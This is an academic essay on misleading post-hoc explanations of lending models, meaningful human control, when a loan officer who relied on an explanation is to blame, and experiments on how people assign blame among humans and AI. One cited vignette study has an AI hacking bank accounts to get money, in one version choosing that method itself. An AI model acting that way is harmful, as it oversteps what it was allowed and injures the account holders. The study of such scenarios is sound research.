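Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design", though they don't mean that software has motives. They compare such explanations to one given by a clerk whose judge has denied someone parole. The clerk doesn't know why, so he looks through the morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a school diploma in prison. He tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk could just as well have said that the reason was not wearing one.

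The comparison fits explanations based only on patterns in a model's past outputs. It fits LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals less well, because they run the model on altered inputs, which is more like asking the judge what she would have decided if the prisoner had had a diploma. If a model ignores T-shirts, changing the T-shirt won't change its output. These methods can still mislead people, but they provide evidence about the model that the clerk doesn't have about the judge.

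Babic and Cohen also answer an objection from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that a decision needs a legitimate justification, which need not be the actual reason. On this view, a bank could tell an applicant that his income was too low, as long as this was true and a proper ground for refusal, even if the model had relied on something else. They reply that a substitute reason would mislead the applicant when he plans his next application.

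A legitimate reason can also hide a discriminatory one. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always says they showed no remorse, but never applies this reason to white defendants. The reason looks acceptable in each case, and only a comparison of many cases reveals the discrimination. Babic and Cohen accept that the law can't demand people's real motives, because people often don't know them. But a bank that uses a readable model can state the actual grounds for its decisions, so they see no reason to let it give substitute reasons.

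### Why require explanations at all

Even a poor explanation can give people something to challenge. The Austrian customer could point out that the company had called her credit very good while the operator had refused her for bad credit. Without a right to information, she would have had only the refusal. Applicants can also look for contradictions between their explanations, and a regulator can hold a company to its explanation.

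The Court of Justice gives a more basic reason, which is that people's right to contest automated decisions protects them much less if they don't know the grounds. For example, an applicant who reads "no steady income" can send in his bank statements.

But these benefits depend on someone checking. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company had broken the law, and the dispute over what it still had to tell the customer reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 contract for that long. If nobody checks, the bank can treat the duty as a formality, and the applicant may wrongly conclude that someone has shown the refusal to be justified.

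### Remedies and their costs

A regulator could set the explanation method in advance, for example by requiring every lender to use the same Shapley calculation and the same baseline. Lenders could then not choose the most flattering method for each case. But one method can't answer every applicant's question, and the regulator might have to keep enforcing it after researchers had found a better one.

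Banks would still choose the model, and equally accurate models can have different explanations. In Bordt and colleagues' test on the German credit records, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A regulator would have trouble proving that a bank should have used a different, equally accurate model.

Auditors could instead test the model themselves. If they were allowed to submit invented applications, they could change an applicant's postcode and see whether the decision changes, or use their own data to compare approval rates between groups. If they also had the code and training data, they could retrain the model and examine the bank's choices. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations, because they then add nothing.

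That may be right for the auditor, but the explanations can still be of some use to the applicant. An audit of 10,000 invented cases could reveal discrimination and still miss that someone entered this applicant's income wrongly. Audits also cost money and need skilled staff, and auditors may miss a fault they don't think to test for. Companies have to reveal trade secrets and customers' data, though the procedure in the Austrian case limits who sees them. Bordt and colleagues add that researchers still need to establish which legal requirements an auditor can check by running a model.

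The most direct remedy is to require readable models. If the bank used the rule "approve everyone with a prosperous postcode", a refused applicant could see exactly why, and the public could ask whether banks should lend on that basis. The bank would still choose among equally accurate models, but it would have to defend its choice openly. However, competitors could copy the rule and applicants could game it. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings.

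Readable models may also be less accurate. Babic and Cohen therefore oppose requiring them everywhere, but tentatively support banning opaque models in some cases that involve democratic freedoms or fair procedure. If Rudin is right, a bank would lose little accuracy by using a readable model. A hospital might lose more, and there is less reason to fear a self-serving explanation from it because hospitals and patients usually both want the right diagnosis. Lending therefore seems a better place than medical imaging to start requiring readable models.

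## Whether a person who relied on an explanation can be responsible

The officer usually doesn't choose the explanation on her screen, but she acts on it. If she signs a refusal that wrongs the applicant, he may want her to answer for it. Her ability to answer for it depends on what she knew and could have found out, and people disagree about how much of a model she has to understand to do so.

### Who has to understand what

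In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive the tracing condition from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action only if they have taken ownership of the way they decided on it. They must see, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may blame or praise them for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this requirement and can't blame the coin, but someone acting under brainwashing doesn't meet it.

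The tracing condition extends this idea to systems that many people build and use. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what its effects are, and that she is answerable for them. It isn't enough for one person to have the technical understanding and another the moral understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave the moral decisions to the commanders. The commanders accept responsibility for those decisions but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience, so neither group meets the condition. The same can happen in a bank. The supplier's engineers may know that their explanation tool sometimes names factors the model never receives, but assume that the bank's officers check the explanations.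 The officers may accept responsibility for the refusals but believe every explanation the tool produces.

The condition is also meant to ensure that people can prevent harm as well as assign blame for it afterwards. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) therefore asks for people who have both knowledge and the ability to act. Similarly, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. An officer who understands the model perfectly but isn't allowed to stop a refusal doesn't control the model.

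### Blameless and culpable ignorance

Under a widely discussed knowledge condition on responsibility, a person is directly responsible for an action only if she knows, or is in a position to know, what she is doing, what will probably follow and why it matters morally. Suppose a nurse injects a patient with poison from an ampoule that the factory mislabelled, and the patient dies. She is responsible for giving the injection but not for the poisoning, because she couldn't have known that the ampoule contained poison. Similarly, a loan officer may know that she is refusing an applicant without knowing that she is refusing him because of where he lives.

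Ignorance is an excuse only if it is blameless. If the label was correct and the nurse didn't read it, her ignorance is her own fault. In such cases, the person is responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, that person would be responsible instead.

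People who rely on complex equipment have a duty of this kind before they use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who finds that his plane's systems prevent him from avoiding a collision. He may be responsible if he could have checked this beforehand and didn't. But he can't check everything himself, so he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who may be responsible if they failed. Designers also have a duty not to make the user's checks impossible or unduly difficult. A supplier neglects this duty if it sells a bank explanations that the bank can't compare with the model.

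Culpable ignorance also complicates the weapons example. If the commanders skipped their training, they were in a position to understand the weapon. If the army offered no training, whoever decided that may be at fault. Someone seems to be responsible unless everyone had a good excuse for what they failed to understand or do.

### Reasons or reliability

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a "proper" understanding, which allows a demanding reading and a modest one. On the demanding reading, the officer has to know why the model refused this applicant. Liu and Xu (2025) come close to this in *Human-controllable AI*, where they say that humans must understand how an AI system makes decisions. The knowledge condition supports the demanding reading, because an officer who doesn't know that a refusal was based on a postcode can't know that she is discriminating.

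Some philosophers add an argument from disagreement. Suppose the officer would have approved an applicant whom the model rejects. The model may have found a pattern that she missed, or it may be wrong. If she sees only the score, she can't weigh the basis for it against her own reasons, so her choice is arbitrary whether she follows the model or overrules it. But if she is allowed to follow the model only when she already agrees with it, its advice is pointless. They conclude that she needs the kind of reasons a colleague would give her, including which facts counted for and against the applicant and how much.

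On the modest reading, she needs to know how reliable the model is, for which applicants, and what the bank should use it for. The wording of the tracing condition favours this reading, since it mentions the system's capabilities and effects but not the reasons for a single output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. His list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with humanitarian law where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off at once and whether an enemy could tamper with it. The general doesn't have to know how the software picks a particular target.

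A defender of the modest reading can also reply to the argument from disagreement that siding with the model isn't arbitrary if it has been right in 90% of past disagreements with officers. However, that record is useful only if this applicant resembles the earlier ones. The officer may also have information that wasn't given to the model, such as the applicant's bank statements, and she can't tell whether it undermines the refusal unless she knows what the refusal was based on. And a model with that record may still refuse some people on grounds that the law forbids.

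Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she starts dancing. He would judge software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest by its accuracy alone. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins mentions the concern that operators may stop noticing cardiac arrests that the software misses, so they still need to know its limits.

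A loan refusal does need an explanation, in his view, because it can do serious harm and someone has to rule out improper grounds such as skin colour. A correct decision isn't enough, because it can be made for a bad reason. If a chess player chooses the best move only because it makes the board look balanced, the move is still good, but nobody should rely on his advice about the next one.

Robbins concludes that banks shouldn't use opaque models to refuse loans. An officer can use an explanation to check a refusal only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable, and in that case, he argues, the bank could write them into an ordinary program. That doesn't follow, because she may know that income is acceptable and skin colour isn't without knowing how much income should count or how it combines with savings. The bank may still need to learn that from data, though it could do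 so with a readable model.

The two readings are closer than they seem, because a model's limits include any tendency to refuse people because of where they live. An audit could reveal this tendency to the officer without explaining any single refusal. Tracing may also be a matter of degree. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, adapts the condition to science and argues that the better scientists can trace how an instrument works, by the standards of their own field, the more control they have over it. If the same is true of lending, an officer who knows the model's error rates has some control, and one who also knows why it refused this applicant has more.

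### Four officers and one refusal

Suppose the applicant who scored 0.3 lives in a segregated city, so refusing him because of his postcode also disadvantages him because of his ethnicity. He would have repaid the loan, and without it he loses his business. Four officers at different banks see his application, and each signs the refusal. Each could have sent the case for review or ordered his payment record from a credit agency, which would have shown that he always paid on time.

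| Officer | On her screen | What she could have known | Does she have an excuse? | Where else responsibility may lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | The score only | That she had no reason for this refusal | Partly | The bank |
| Beth | "Postcode not prosperous" (true) | The real ground | No | The bank and the supplier |
| Carol | "Irregular repayment history" (false) | Nothing that would make her doubt the reason | Yes | The supplier, the bank or nobody |
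| Dora | The same false reason, with a warning | That the stated reason was false | Only if she couldn't act on the warning | The bank and the supplier |

Ana isn't responsible for discriminating, because she couldn't tell from the score that the refusal was based on the applicant's postcode. But she knew she was refusing him without knowing why. On the demanding reading of the tracing condition, she should have sent the case for review. On the modest reading, she may have understood enough if the bank had told her how reliable the model was for applicants like him. She could then answer for relying on the model without being to blame for this error. If her bank didn't allow officers to delay a refusal, whoever made that rule would be responsible.

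Beth can't plead ignorance, because she read the real reason for the refusal and anyone who works in the city can see what a postcode stands for there. Robbins argues that explanations should go to the person who uses the system, because that person knows enough to judge whether the stated reasons are acceptable. Beth could have stopped the refusal after reading the explanation, but she didn't. The managers who put such a model into use share the responsibility, and so does the supplier if it built the model for lending in cities like this one.

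Carol has the same excuse as the nurse with the mislabelled ampoule. An irregular repayment history is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, and she had no reason to think the model had used a different one. She would lose this excuse if she had had the applicant's payment record in front of her, or if other applicants had already shown her that the same reason was false in their cases.

The supplier is then probably responsible for Carol's refusal. Its engineers could have discovered the fault by comparing the tool's reasons with the list of the model's inputs, which doesn't include repayment history. The manager who bought the tool could have made the same comparison, unless the supplier had given her a false list. It is hard to believe that everyone could miss such a crude error without being at fault. If the error were subtler, such as an attribution that hides how income and postcode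 combine, the supplier and the bank might both have run the best available tests and found nothing, and then perhaps nobody would be at fault.

Dora's screen also said, "This may not be the model's reason. Check the payment record before refusing." If she had ordered the record, she would have learned that the stated reason was false, though not what the real one was. She is at fault for not checking. But a warning can also shift blame onto an officer without helping her. If every screen said that explanations may be inaccurate, and Dora had four minutes for each case and no access to payment records, she couldn't act on the warning, and the managers who set her working conditions would be responsible. The supplier at least disclosed the fault, but that doesn't excuse it for selling a tool that names factors the model never receives.

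### Nobody responsible, or the wrong person

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Carol's case shows a different problem, because she seems responsible but isn't. She had the training and the authority, she signed the refusal, and she can give a reason that any lender would accept. But she didn't understand what she was relying on, and she had no reason to suspect this. Holding her responsible is therefore a mistake, whether the supplier is at fault or nobody is.

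A responsibility gap is easier to notice than misplaced responsibility, because the applicant asks who is responsible and nobody can tell him. Lawmakers can respond by making the bank pay for the harm regardless of fault. When responsibility is misplaced, the inquiry is likely to stop at Carol. She takes undeserved blame, nobody questions the supplier, and the tool keeps producing false reasons. On paper, her refusal looks the same as one by an officer who had a true reason and understood it.

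An investigator can tell the two officers apart by testing the reason as well as recording it. She would first check whether the model receives the factor Carol named and, if it does, change that factor and run the model again. If the reason is false, she would ask what the bank told Carol about the tool and whether Carol had the time and means to check it.

### Whether a false explanation is worse than none

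A nurse won't use an unlabelled ampoule, but she may well use a mislabelled one. This suggests a false explanation is worse than none. Ana knows she has no reason for the refusal, so she may look for one, while Carol stops looking because she thinks she already has one.

But officers may be less careful than nurses. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) describes a human tendency to passively accept what automated systems offer. If Ana signs every refusal the model recommends, she protects applicants no better than Carol does.

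How much a false explanation affects decisions depends on how much more often officers investigate when they have no explanation. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 100 people, and officers reverse half of the wrong refusals they investigate. If they investigate 30 when they have no explanation and 10 when they have a false one, they reverse 15 and 5. If they investigate none in either case, the false explanation doesn't change the decisions. These numbers are invented, and the experiments on overreliance don't support a single figure for every task.

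A false explanation may be better than none if the applicant sees it and can disprove it with his payment record. So the claim is most plausible for explanations that only the officer sees, or that neither she nor the applicant can check.

The claim is stronger when it is about responsibility. Suppose Ana and Carol sign the same wrong refusal without looking into it. Ana is at fault because she knew she had no reason for it. Carol may not be, although her file makes her look more accountable than Ana. But if Carol would have signed whatever the screen said, she wasn't relying on the explanation, so she can't use it as an excuse and is as much at fault as Ana.

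### Answering without being at fault

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose a form of responsibility that doesn't require fault, which they call strict moral answerability. They focus on AI agents that take many actions in a row, such as one that handles a researcher's email. She can't approve every message without losing the benefit of the agent, so she decides in advance what rules and values it should follow and when it should hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. In their view, because she could have taken precautions, she has to answer for what the agent does even if she did nothing wrong.

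A loan model makes separate decisions, so officers can still stop each one, and Baum and colleagues see rules set in advance as an addition to such intervention. A bank could still use such rules. Its head of credit could require a second officer to review every refusal that a different postcode would reverse. Software could apply this rule by running the model twice, and nobody would have to understand the network. Any bank with the rule would have reviewed this applicant's case, whatever explanation was on the officer's screen.

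The proposal also helps identify who should answer for a failure. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures to specify the right rules, to translate them into a form the system can use, to make the system comply with them, and to inspect the results. The head of credit should answer for the failure if she never thought of a postcode rule, but if she wrote one and the supplier's software ignored it, the supplier should. Distinguishing these failures identifies particular people, as the tracing condition requires, rather than just the bank.

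But a manager can answer for a refusal without being to blame for it. The applicant may want someone to admit having wronged him, and a manager who took every reasonable precaution can't honestly do that. She can tell him why the bank refused him only if she can find out. If she has only the reason from Carol's screen, she will repeat that false reason to him in good faith.

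## How explanations change whom people blame

Carol signed a wrongful loan refusal because her screen showed a false but believable reason for it. The applicant, her manager or a jury may blame her, even if she doesn't deserve it, or they may blame the model, the supplier or even the applicant. The explanation in the file could influence whom they blame, since it may be their only account of why the bank refused the loan.

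### Scapegoats and crumple zones

People already blame AI systems that don't explain their outputs. In 2022, Lima and colleagues predicted that post-hoc explanations would misdirect blame by making people blame AI systems more and by obscuring the developers' responsibility. They started from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that we blame people in response to the reasons they acted on. If a model's output comes with reasons, people may think that the model acted on them and blame it. An explanation may also make the model seem more capable and more deliberate.

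Lima and colleagues also worried that explanations would give applicants a false sense of control, and that this would affect how others judge them. If an explanation shows that an applicant would have got the loan with a prosperous postcode, people may hold him partly responsible for the refusal, even if he can't afford to move. They predicted that companies could exploit this misplaced blame by using both the model and the applicant as scapegoats.

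Lima and colleagues expect the model to draw blame away from people, but Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" implies that some people will get too much of it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. The name refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. At the bank, Carol would get blame that belongs to the managers and the supplier.

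### What happens when the AI explains itself

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people. In one, they varied whether an AI system gave a simple explanation for its decision. This made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. But if the explanation was openly discriminatory, for example because it cited race or gender, people blamed the developers and users more, though they didn't blame the AI more.

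In the other two studies, blame for developers depended mainly on how fair the decision seemed, and blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Neither fairness nor harm had much effect on blame for the AI, which depended on whether people thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. That last finding is a correlation, based partly on participants' written comments. If it is right, a one-line explanation probably won't make people blame a model they would otherwise have excused.

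These results count against the prediction that giving reasons makes a model look blameworthy. They partly support the hope that explanations help people hold humans responsible, but only when the explanation reveals something wrong. "Postcode not prosperous" might reveal something wrong in a segregated city, while "irregular repayment history" wouldn't. This gives a bank another reason to prefer the second explanation, whether or not it is true.

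Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues studied blame using a mushroom-identification app in *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024). Participants used the app's advice to decide which mushrooms to pick, then imagined that the app's mistake had led them to poison a friend. They rated blame from 1 to 7. The two studies had 410 and 501 participants.

| Study and explanation | Blame for the AI | Blame for oneself |
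|---|---|---|
| First study, none | 4.15 | 5.34 |
| First study, heat map and similar images | 3.72 | 5.53 |
| Second study, none | 4.72 | 4.61 |
| Second study, heat map | 4.53 | 4.71 |
| Second study, similar images | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| Second study, highlighted regions with labels | 4.60 | 4.74 |

In the first study, people who saw explanations blamed the AI significantly less, the opposite of what Lima and colleagues had predicted. The second study didn't confirm this result. Its estimates were in the same direction but much smaller, and with about 125 people in each group, it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the first study. Self-blame didn't differ significantly in either study.

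The first result may be because an explanation gives people a chance to notice the error, which makes it harder for them to blame the AI. In the second study, people who thought they could have recognised the mistake blamed themselves slightly more. But how much people blamed themselves was unrelated to how much they blamed the AI, which doesn't suggest that they were using the AI as a scapegoat. People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more.

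### Feeling less responsible while deciding

Matschak and colleagues asked about responsibility without telling people that anything had gone wrong. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers set the AI to be wrong half the time. About half the participants saw Shapley values with the advice. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

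People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more responsible, and those who considered it more responsible more often gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the researchers' statistical model, the link between transparency and these mistakes had three parts:

- Through responsibility, greater transparency went with more mistakes (+0.22).
- Through trust in the AI's competence, it also went with more mistakes (+0.21).
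- Apart from these two routes, it went with fewer mistakes (−0.26).

The sum is +0.17, so people who found the AI more transparent made more of these mistakes overall. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not how transparent or responsible the AI seemed. Seeing an explanation correlated at only 0.10 with holding the AI responsible, which could easily be chance in a sample this size. People also gave their ratings after the task, so some may have held the AI responsible because they had followed its advice. The study gives a bank a reason to ask whether its officers feel responsible for their decisions, but it is weak evidence that explanations make them feel less responsible.

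### Sharing a mistake with an AI

Other experiments compare blame for humans and AI without varying the explanation. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, in which 1,801 people read stories about a two-member lending team that had made a mistake. The team paired an employee with either an AI system or a human colleague, and the story didn't reveal which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the employee. Some imagined being the employee, and others judged as observers.

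| The team's mistake | Who judged | Extra responsibility for the employee with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating against applicants | The employee | +7.0 |
| Falsifying clients' finances or misnumbering files | An observer | +12.2 |
| Lending more than clients could repay | The employee | +10.4 |
| Discriminating against applicants (repeat) | An observer | +9.0 |
| Discriminating against applicants (repeat) | The employee | +10.3 |

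The last column compares an AI partner with a human one, so it doesn't mean people always held the employee more responsible than the AI. In the first experiment, participants who imagined working with an AI gave themselves 47.8 points, slightly less than half. In the second, observers gave the employee about 65 points.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to autonomy. People saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, and in the second experiment that perception statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points. The results fit the idea of a crumple zone, since the human received extra responsibility without having done anything worse. But they can't show that the extra responsibility was excessive, because the stories left open who was at fault. The experiments also weren't preregistered, so the researchers hadn't publicly committed to their analysis in advance.

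Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that blame can shift from the user to the AI when the AI makes more of the choices. In their story, an AI hacked bank accounts to get money. When the user told it to do this, people rated the user's blame at 86.7 out of 100 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the ratings were 49.7 for the user and 73.7 for the AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made little further difference.

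A loan model that recommends a refusal is between these cases. The bank chose the model's purpose, but nobody chose the exact grounds for the refusal. An explanation might lead people to blame the model more if it gives the impression that the model chose those grounds, or might lead them to blame the bank more if it shows a rule that the bank could have checked. Carro and Lagnado didn't test either possibility.

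### When the law can't blame the machine

An AI can't be a defendant or pay damages, so courts have to assign any blame for it to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign that blame, with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as the loss of a company's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the AI couldn't legally bear fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

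One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI no longer shared the fault, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell, whereas it would have risen to 55% if the company had taken over the AI's share.

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants shifted at least some of its fault to the victim or the user. Many of these participants scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 judgments, the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase. This is the best evidence here for the worry that blaming the AI can end up hurting the person it harmed. It doesn't show that explanations cause this, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the explanations.

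In experiments, mock jurors judging radiologists also responded to information about how an AI performs and how people use it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports a 2025 study in which 652 mock jurors read about a missed brain bleed and 682 read about a missed cancer. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the percentage who sided with the patient.

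| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the problem too, and only 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the problem, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Carol's case is most like the second row, because she and the model made the same mistake. Jurors treated a radiologist in that position about the same as one who had worked without AI. Agreeing with the AI clearly protected the radiologist only when jurors also learned how rarely it missed a problem, and the error rates helped less in the cancer case.

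A later experiment by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, varied whether the radiologist also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist had wrongly found no bleeding, and the patient's injury was the same in both versions. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

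Recording a judgment before seeing the model's advice might therefore protect a loan officer from blame as well as from overreliance. But AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that nobody knows whether a second reading reduces blame when the AI also misses the problem, which is the situation Carol would be in. Fear of blame may also discourage people from overruling AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, which can lead to unnecessary tests for patients.

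### Why the results differ

The studies ask people in different positions to judge. Someone pricing cars is still making decisions, while a juror knows that a patient has suffered brain damage and has to decide whether the doctor failed. An officer might feel that the model is responsible when she signs a refusal, then find that others hold her responsible once the refusal proves wrong. If so, she would check less and be blamed more. This is a guess, since no study here measured, in the same case, both how responsible the decision-maker felt and how much others blamed her.

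However, people who imagine having caused the harm do accept blame. Participants in the lending experiments took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, and people who imagined poisoning a friend blamed themselves at least as much as they blamed the app. Accepting blame in an imagined scenario has no consequences, so a real loan officer who could lose her job might answer differently.

How a study asks about blame also limits what we can learn from it. In the mushroom studies, people rated each party separately, so they could blame the app and themselves equally. In the lending experiments, any points people took from the AI went to the employee, so blaming one less meant blaming the other more. The radiology jurors could only find for or against the radiologist, so we can't tell from their answers whether he was taking blame that belonged to the hospital or the AI's developer.

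The content of an explanation probably affects blame more than its presence does. An openly discriminatory reason gives people grounds to blame the developers and users. A heat map that marks the wrong part of a mushroom may lead people to think the user should have noticed the mistake. An ordinary reason that fits the decision does neither, which may be why simple explanations had no effect in the 2023 study. Jurors can use an error rate to judge how reasonable it was to rely on the AI or overrule it, although the rate doesn't explain any single output.

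Lima and colleagues' original argument also relied on the idea that explanations make a model seem more intentional. This part of the argument looks doubtful because people in the second mushroom study who thought the AI had a mind of its own didn't blame it more, and Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing everyday AI systems as having minds. Blame seems to depend more on whether the AI or a person appears to have made the choice.

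### A test of false explanations

These experiments compare explanations with no explanation, or compare reasons that differ in how acceptable they are, so they don't test whether a believable but false reason like Carol's makes people blame the wrong person. To test that, researchers would have to vary the explanation's faithfulness while keeping its plausibility the same.

A suitable experiment could use two versions of one refusal. In both, the applicant has always paid his bills on time, and the screen shows "irregular repayment history" as the reason. In the faithful version, the model received a mistaken payment record and relied on it. In the unfaithful version, it received no payment record and relied on a mistyped salary. The words on the screen, the harm and the officer's chance to check the payment record are the same. Both refusals result from an innocent mistake, so discrimination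 can't explain any difference in blame. A third group of participants would see the refusal without a reason.

People playing loan officers would decide whether to sign the refusal or order the payment record, and rate how responsible they felt. Others, acting as jurors, would then read the file of an officer who had signed. They would rate separately how much they blamed the officer, the bank, the supplier, the model and the applicant, then divide the damages among those who can legally pay.

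At this stage, jurors in the faithful and unfaithful versions would have identical files, so any difference in whom they blame would be due to chance. Comparing them with the third group would show whether having a reason on file changes whom jurors blame. The reason could reduce blame for the officer, because she seems to have had good grounds, or increase blame for the applicant, because it suggests that he pays late.

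The researchers would then tell the jurors what the model had really relied on and ask them to judge again. If the explanation had misdirected blame, jurors in the unfaithful version should shift blame from the officer or the applicant to the supplier or the bank. Jurors in the faithful version would also learn of a mistake, the false payment record, so the researchers could separate the effect of an unfaithful explanation from that of learning that something had gone wrong. If jurors still blamed the officer even though she had no reason to doubt her screen, that would be evidence of a crumple zone.

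The researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first mushroom study. They could then repeat the experiment with a model that actually relies on postcode. Jurors might blame the officer more once they learned that she had taken part in discrimination, even though the screen had hidden it from her.
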